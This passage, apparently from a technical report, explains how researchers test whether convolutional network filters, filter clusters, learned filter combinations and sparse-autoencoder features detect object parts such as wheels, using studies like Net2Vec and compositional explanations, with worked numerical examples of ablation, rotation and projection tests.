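One way to get a realistic value is to copy it from a run where the car's wheels are visible. The filter's map from that run replaces its new map when the network runs on the version with the wheels hidden. In the invented example, hiding the wheels lowered the score from 70 to 50. If the copied map raises it to 54, this filter alone restores 4 of the 20 lost points. If copying a matched filter's map typically restores half a point, the wheel filter is clearly doing something that most filters in its layer aren't.

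Copying can also reveal redundancy that ablation misses. With the wheels hidden, filters A and B both give 0, so the capped total is 0. Copying in A's map from the version with visible wheels restores the total to 10, even though switching A off had made no difference.

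## Is a single filter the right thing to test?

A filter can fail every test for wheels even though the network recognises wheels well. The network may spread its information about wheels over several filters, each of which responds to only some wheels or to only part of a wheel. Or the filter may respond to both wheels and other things, which later layers tell apart by combining its values with those of other filters.

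### One part, several filters

At each position, a layer gives one number per filter, which makes 512 in the fourth block of VGG-16. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Unsupervised learning of object semantic parts from internal states of CNNs*, treat those 512 numbers as a single pattern and look for patterns that recur:

1. Run the network on cropped photographs of one kind of object, such as cars, and collect the list of 512 numbers at many random positions.
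2. Rescale each list to the same overall size, so that only the proportions between filters matter.
3. Sort the lists into clusters of similar ones, then merge clusters that are nearly the same. Cars end up with 176.
4. To look for a part in a new photograph, measure how close the list at each position is to a cluster's average.

The method uses part labels only for scoring. Wang and colleagues scored it on photographs in which people had marked points such as the centre of a wheel. A detection counted as correct if it fell within about 56 pixels of the point, in a crop at least 224 pixels across. The table gives the mean AP over each object's marked points. The last column is for a classifier trained on the labelled points, using the same 512 numbers.

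| Object | Best single filter | Best cluster | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 38 | 45 | 58 |
| Motorbike | 35 | 45 | 56 |
| Bus | 42 | 49 | 68 |
| Bicycle | 40 | 50 | 57 |
| Train | 25 | 30 | 49 |
| Aeroplane | 26 | 30 | 53 |

The clusters do better than single filters for all six objects. Luck in picking the best cluster is unlikely to explain this, since there were fewer clusters than filters to pick from. The classifier does better still, so the layer holds more information about these parts than the clusters capture.

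The clusters' advantage depends on the rescaling in the second step. On cars, 512 clusters score 48 with rescaling and 35 without it, below the single filters' 38. Wang and colleagues suggest that the visual information is in the proportions between the filters' values rather than their overall strength. A shadow on a wheel, for example, might halve every filter's value but leave the proportions unchanged.

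Single filters still detect some parts better than clusters do. For the nose of an aeroplane, the best filter scores 41 and the best cluster 21. Many clusters also respond to two to four parts that look alike, such as a car's side window and its front window. Because the experiment used only cropped images of vehicles, it doesn't show how a wheel cluster would respond to a frying pan.

Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, use labels from the start. They took 682 concepts with pixel labels from Broden, the collection behind Network Dissection, and learned a set of weights for each concept, with one weight per filter. The combination predicts the concept at every position where

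Σ *w*ₖ *f*ₖ > 0.

Here *w*ₖ is the weight of filter *k*, and *f*ₖ is 1 if that filter is above its usual threshold at the position and 0 otherwise. Suppose the weights for "wheel" are +1 for a filter that responds to curves and −2 for one that responds to car doors. The prediction is "wheel" where only the curve filter fires, because the sum is 1, but not where both fire, because the sum is −1.

They picked the best single filter and learned the combination's weights on one set of images, then scored both on another. In AlexNet's fifth layer, the combination's IoU was at least as good as the best filter's for 75.7% of concepts. In a second task, detecting whether an image contained the concept, the combination did at least as well for 88.1%. The concepts for which the single filter did better mostly had few training images or covered less than 1% of the picture.

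The combinations for parts don't need many filters. Their average IoU peaked at eight of the 256 filters and then fell, which Fong and Vedaldi attribute to less stable training as the number of weights grows. Filters with a high IoU on their own also tended to get large weights. The correlation was significant for 82% of the concepts in the fifth layer, so testing filters one at a time is still a reasonable way to find the main contributors.

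These combinations can evidently confuse a part with its object, just as a single filter can. The learned weights for "wheel" are very close to those for "bicycle", with a cosine similarity of 0.86, where 1 would mean identical proportions. The IoU scores also count only images that contain the concept, so a wheel combination isn't penalized for firing throughout an image without wheels.

### One filter, several triggers

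Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues found a filter that responds to cows' legs and cats' paws as well as cars' wheels, so it would fail as a wheel detector. Its behaviour has at least two possible explanations.

A single filter may respond to several unrelated features, in which case researchers call it polysemantic. Such filters are useful because, as Fong and Vedaldi point out, a layer usually has far fewer filters than there are things worth recognising in a complex scene. If one filter responds to wheels, legs and paws, and another to vehicles, the two together identify wheels.

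The filter may instead respond to one thing that wheels, legs and paws share. All three are often at the bottom of the object, where something dark meets the ground. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues suspect this kind of explanation.

New photographs could distinguish between the two explanations. If the filter detects something dark that meets the ground, it should respond to a flowerpot on a patio but not to a bicycle wheel hanging on a white wall. If it has learned wheels, legs and paws separately, it should respond to the wheel but not the flowerpot. The original observation came from the ten strongest responses within each kind of object, so the filter may also respond only weakly to one of the three parts, with nothing else on that animal or vehicle producing a stronger response.

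An either-or label, "wheel or leg or paw", describes the filter's behaviour but doesn't show which explanation is right. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, search for such labels automatically. They use the scoring from Network Dissection, but also allow formulas that join labels with AND, OR and NOT. At each step, the program extends the ten best formulas by one label and keeps the ten with the highest IoU. For the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a scene-recognition network, the mean IoU rose from 0.059 with a single label to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten labels.

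One unit shows why this can help. Its best single label was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A formula of length ten, which included baseball fields, tennis courts and volleyball courts but excluded football fields, reached 0.17. So the unit responds to sports grounds fairly generally, and "bullring" described it poorly.

Any filter's score is likely to improve somewhat, though, because a longer formula can always do at least as well on the images used to find it. If a filter's IoU with a label is *J*, adding another label that doesn't overlap with the first raises the score whenever the filter fires on more than *J*/(1 + *J*) of the new label's area. At an IoU of 0.059, this threshold is only 5.6%, so adding a label can raise the score even if the filter misses 94% of the label's area. Testing on held-out images is therefore even more important for an either-or label than for a single word,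 because the program has tried many more candidates.

Mu and Andreas read the formulas for 128 randomly chosen units and judged that 40 of them (31%) were polysemantic. The other 88 each made sense as one idea, but the words in 28 of their formulas had no obvious connection. One such formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", and the pictures showed that the unit responds to vertical rails, for which Broden has no label. The filter for wheels, legs and paws could similarly be responding to a shape that all three share.

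The 31% also applies only to strong responses. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) divides each unit's values into several ranges and finds a formula for each. Across all ranges, about 85% of 128 inspected units responded to unrelated things. Many of the formulas for weaker responses were lists like "black or blue or grey", which cover most of the collection, so part of the increase may come from responses too weak to mean anything. But later layers also receive the weaker values, and a threshold that makes a filter appear to detect only wheels may hide other things it responds to. Longer formulas don't fully solve this. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) acknowledges that current formulas only partly capture how a neuron mixes concepts.

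### Mixing the filters at random

If networks spread the detection of a part over many filters, and one filter can respond to many different things, single filters might be no more meaningful than arbitrary mixtures of them. Fong and Vedaldi cite Szegedy and colleagues (2014), who found that the images that most strongly activated random mixtures of a layer's units looked as coherent as those for single units. Bau and colleagues designed their rotation test to check, using labelled pixels, whether single units are more meaningful than mixtures.

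Two filters are enough to show what a rotation does. One gives 10 on wheels and the other gives 10 on grass. Replace them with two mixtures, their sum and their difference, each divided by √2:

| | Wheel filter | Grass filter | Sum / √2 | (Grass − wheel) / √2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On a wheel | 10 | 0 | 7.1 | −7.1 |
| On grass | 0 | 10 | 7.1 | 7.1 |

We can recover the original values from the two mixtures, so no information is lost. But the sum responds equally to wheels and grass, so a label still fits only one of the two maps.

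The 80% drop in matched concepts described earlier came from a full random rotation of the 256 fifth-layer filters in an AlexNet trained on scenes. The drop was smaller when Bau and colleagues rotated the filters only part of the way.

This is strong evidence that the labels are not an accident of the method. The mixtures were tested with the same images, threshold and long list of concepts, so chance should have produced as many labels for them as for the filters. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two networks and found a clear drop in both. Szegedy and colleagues probably got a different result because they relied on top images.

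The test provides weaker evidence about whether a single filter is the best place to look for a part. In a random mixture of 256 filters, each filter's weight is typically about one-sixteenth. If detecting a wheel depends on eight filters in particular proportions, a random mixture has almost no chance of matching those proportions. The experiment therefore shows that single filters match concepts better than random mixtures do, which is consistent with the finding in *Net2Vec* that chosen mixtures often do better than single filters.

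A network also doesn't need its filters to line up with concepts. If the next layer undoes the rotation before using the values, the network's outputs stay exactly the same. Zhou and colleagues retrained AlexNet's upper layers on both the original and the rotated fifth layer, and accuracy was 51.9% with the original and 51.7% with the rotated one. Finding few wheel filters is therefore weak evidence that a network can't recognise wheels.

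Training can also affect how well filters line up with concepts. Zhou and colleagues trained an AlexNet with batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales each layer's values during training. Its accuracy was about the same as without the technique (50.5% against 50.0%), but far fewer concepts matched a unit. The researchers suspect that the rescaling makes it easier for the network to rotate its filters as it learns.

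### Features from a sparse autoencoder

Clusters and learned weights are two ways of finding better units than filters. Many researchers now use a third, the sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a layer's numbers as a longer list of mostly zeros. For a list of numbers **x** from the layer, it computes

**z** = ReLU(*W*(**x** − **b**)) and then **x̂** = *V***z** + **b**.

Training adjusts *W*, *V* and **b** to make **x̂** as close as possible to **x** while keeping most of **z** at zero. Each number in **z** is called a feature. Nobody supplies labels, so the features need not correspond to anything people can name.

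In a convolutional layer, the autoencoder would apply the same weights at every position. Each feature would then be a weighted sum of the layer's maps followed by a rectifier, which makes it a convolutional filter with a 1×1 window. Its map would have the same coarse grid and large receptive field as the layer's maps, and an outline in it could just as easily come from fur, edges or a centred object.

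Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, report the most striking improvement. They compared features with the original units of CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. Their score is the average similarity between pairs of images, weighted by how strongly both images activate the unit, with a separate network judging the similarity. The best original unit scored 0.01 in every layer they tested. The best feature scored between 0.57 and 0.73 when the autoencoder had as many features as the layer had units, and 1.00 when it had 64 times as many. (These figures are for the simpler of their two types of autoencoder.)

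People were shown the top images for two units and asked which set was more focused on one thing. Their answers agreed with the score 79% of the time, and 93.5% of the time when the two units' scores were furthest apart.

But the baseline of 0.01 is probably too harsh. The score first stretches each unit's values to run from 0 to 1. Imagine a unit that gives 1 on 100 photographs of parrots and 0.5 on the other 9,900 photographs, because its ordinary value happens to lie in the middle of its range. Nearly all the weight then falls on pairs without parrots. If parrots have a similarity of 0.9 to one another and all other pairs have 0, the unit scores less than 0.001. A feature that gives 1 on the same parrots and 0 elsewhere scores 0.9, although the two rank the photographs identically. (This assumes that the score divides by the total weight. The printed formula divides by the number of pairs,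 which would make a score of 1.00 impossible for a rarely active feature.)

A convolutional filter often outputs zero after a rectifier, so this would affect it much less than it affects CLIP's units. We therefore can't use the 0.01 to estimate what filters would score. A high score also doesn't mean a feature detects a part, since a feature that fired only on two copies of one photograph would score about 1.

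Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, use a measure closer to the tests in this report. They trained autoencoders on CLIP and on DINOv2, another image network, and matched the features to attributes that people had labelled, such as the pattern on a bird's belly. For each attribute, their program picks the feature that matches best, sets aside the images that feature accounts for, and looks for another feature to cover the rest. It stops when adding a feature no longer improves the F1 score.

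Larger autoencoders do better on this matching partly because they offer more features to choose from. Klotz and colleagues therefore subtract the score of an untrained autoencoder of the same size. They also made pairs of synthetic pictures that differ in one attribute, such as a solid or striped belly, and checked whether the matched features switched on or off as expected. Larger autoencoders matched better, but their features tended to respond less well to these changes, so they recommend a moderate size. Several existing interpretability measures did not reliably distinguish a trained autoencoder from an untrained one.

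Neither study compares its features with convolutional filters on labelled parts. Pach and colleagues use CLIP's own units as the baseline and measure how alike the activating images are, while Klotz and colleagues use an untrained autoencoder as the baseline and measure agreement with labels. These results don't establish that features match parts better than filters do, though this is plausible, because the autoencoder can find proportions that a single filter can't express.

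The known failures of autoencoders also resemble those of filters. Klotz and colleagues list three from earlier work. An autoencoder can split one concept over several features, so that each has low recall. It can also leave gaps in a general feature, so that a dog-head feature doesn't respond to poodles because a separate poodle feature does, or merge things that occur together, such as heads and collars. Top images would reveal none of these failures, but measuring recall on held-out images would reveal the first two, and masking the collar would reveal the third.

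The autoencoder's copy of the layer, **x̂**, is never perfect, so putting it into the network can lower the score for "dog" even with every feature on. The effect of switching off one feature should therefore be measured as the difference between the score with the full **x̂** and the score with that feature removed from **x̂**.

### A label that the network never uses

A good match is weaker evidence when the method has more freedom to combine filters. Suppose someone labels 200 photographs "wheel" or "no wheel" by tossing a coin, and represents each photograph by a list of the average value of each of a layer's 256 maps. Unless one of these lists is a weighted sum of others, some set of 256 weights will reproduce all 200 labels, but the same weights would be right only about half the time on new photographs.

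Testing on held-out images reveals this kind of overfitting, which does happen in practice. For 133 concepts, Fong and Vedaldi's combinations of fifth-layer filters classified images worse than a single filter did, and 103 of those concepts had at most 20 positive training examples.

A combination can also pass on any number of new images and still have nothing to do with how the network recognises objects. Take two filters, C and D, whose values the next layer simply adds together:

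| | Filter C | Filter D | C − D | C + D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel visible | 7 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| No wheel | 3 | 7 | −4 | 10 |

C − D detects wheels perfectly. But the next layer receives only the sum, which is 10 with or without a wheel, so the wheel's presence doesn't affect anything after this point.

Switching off the filters one at a time would give the wrong answer here. Without C, the sum drops by 7 when a wheel is visible and by 3 when it isn't, which looks just like a filter that the network uses for wheels. The experiment has to remove the combination and leave everything else alone. For weights **w** and layer values **v**, that means replacing **v** with

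**v** − (**w** · **v** / **w** · **w**) **w**.

Removing **w** = (1, −1) turns both (7, 3) and (3, 7) into (5, 5). The information about wheels is gone, but the network's output doesn't change because the sum is still 10. In a real layer, removing any combination will probably change the output a little, so the test should compare the drop with that from removing other combinations that vary about as much from photograph to photograph.
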